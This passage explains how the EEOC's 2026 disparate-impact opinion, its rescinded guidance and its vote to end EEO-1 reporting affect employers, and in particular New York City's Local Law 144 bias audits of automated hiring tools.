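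The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. An employer that stops testing because of the opinion could lose in a court that rejects it. On 30 June 2026, the EEOC rescinded two guidance documents that were almost 40 years old, and former leaders of federal agencies warned that the opinion itself was a risk to employers (Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026)). The planned withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines would not change how other agencies interpret them, according to the EEOC's account in the National Law Review.

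A company that hires across the country now faces conflicting pressures. New York City makes it publish impact ratios, and a California court may ask what it did about a bad one. If it changes its model to improve the ratio, the federal government may regard the change as intentional discrimination. The safest course is probably to look for the cause of a bad ratio and remove inputs that do not help predict good work. The company can then defend the change as improving the model for everyone.

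The federal changes could also directly disrupt New York's audits. Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form on which large employers report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC each year. The EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing this reporting requirement in July and voted 2–1 to do so on 8 December (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that companies misused the figures to favour some groups and that investigators can still subpoena data. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against, said discrimination would become harder to prove.

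Employers can still calculate selection rates without the form, because it counts employees rather than applicants. But the city's rules require ratios for each category that employers must report on the form. Read literally, the rules may soon require no ratios unless the city writes its own list of groups.
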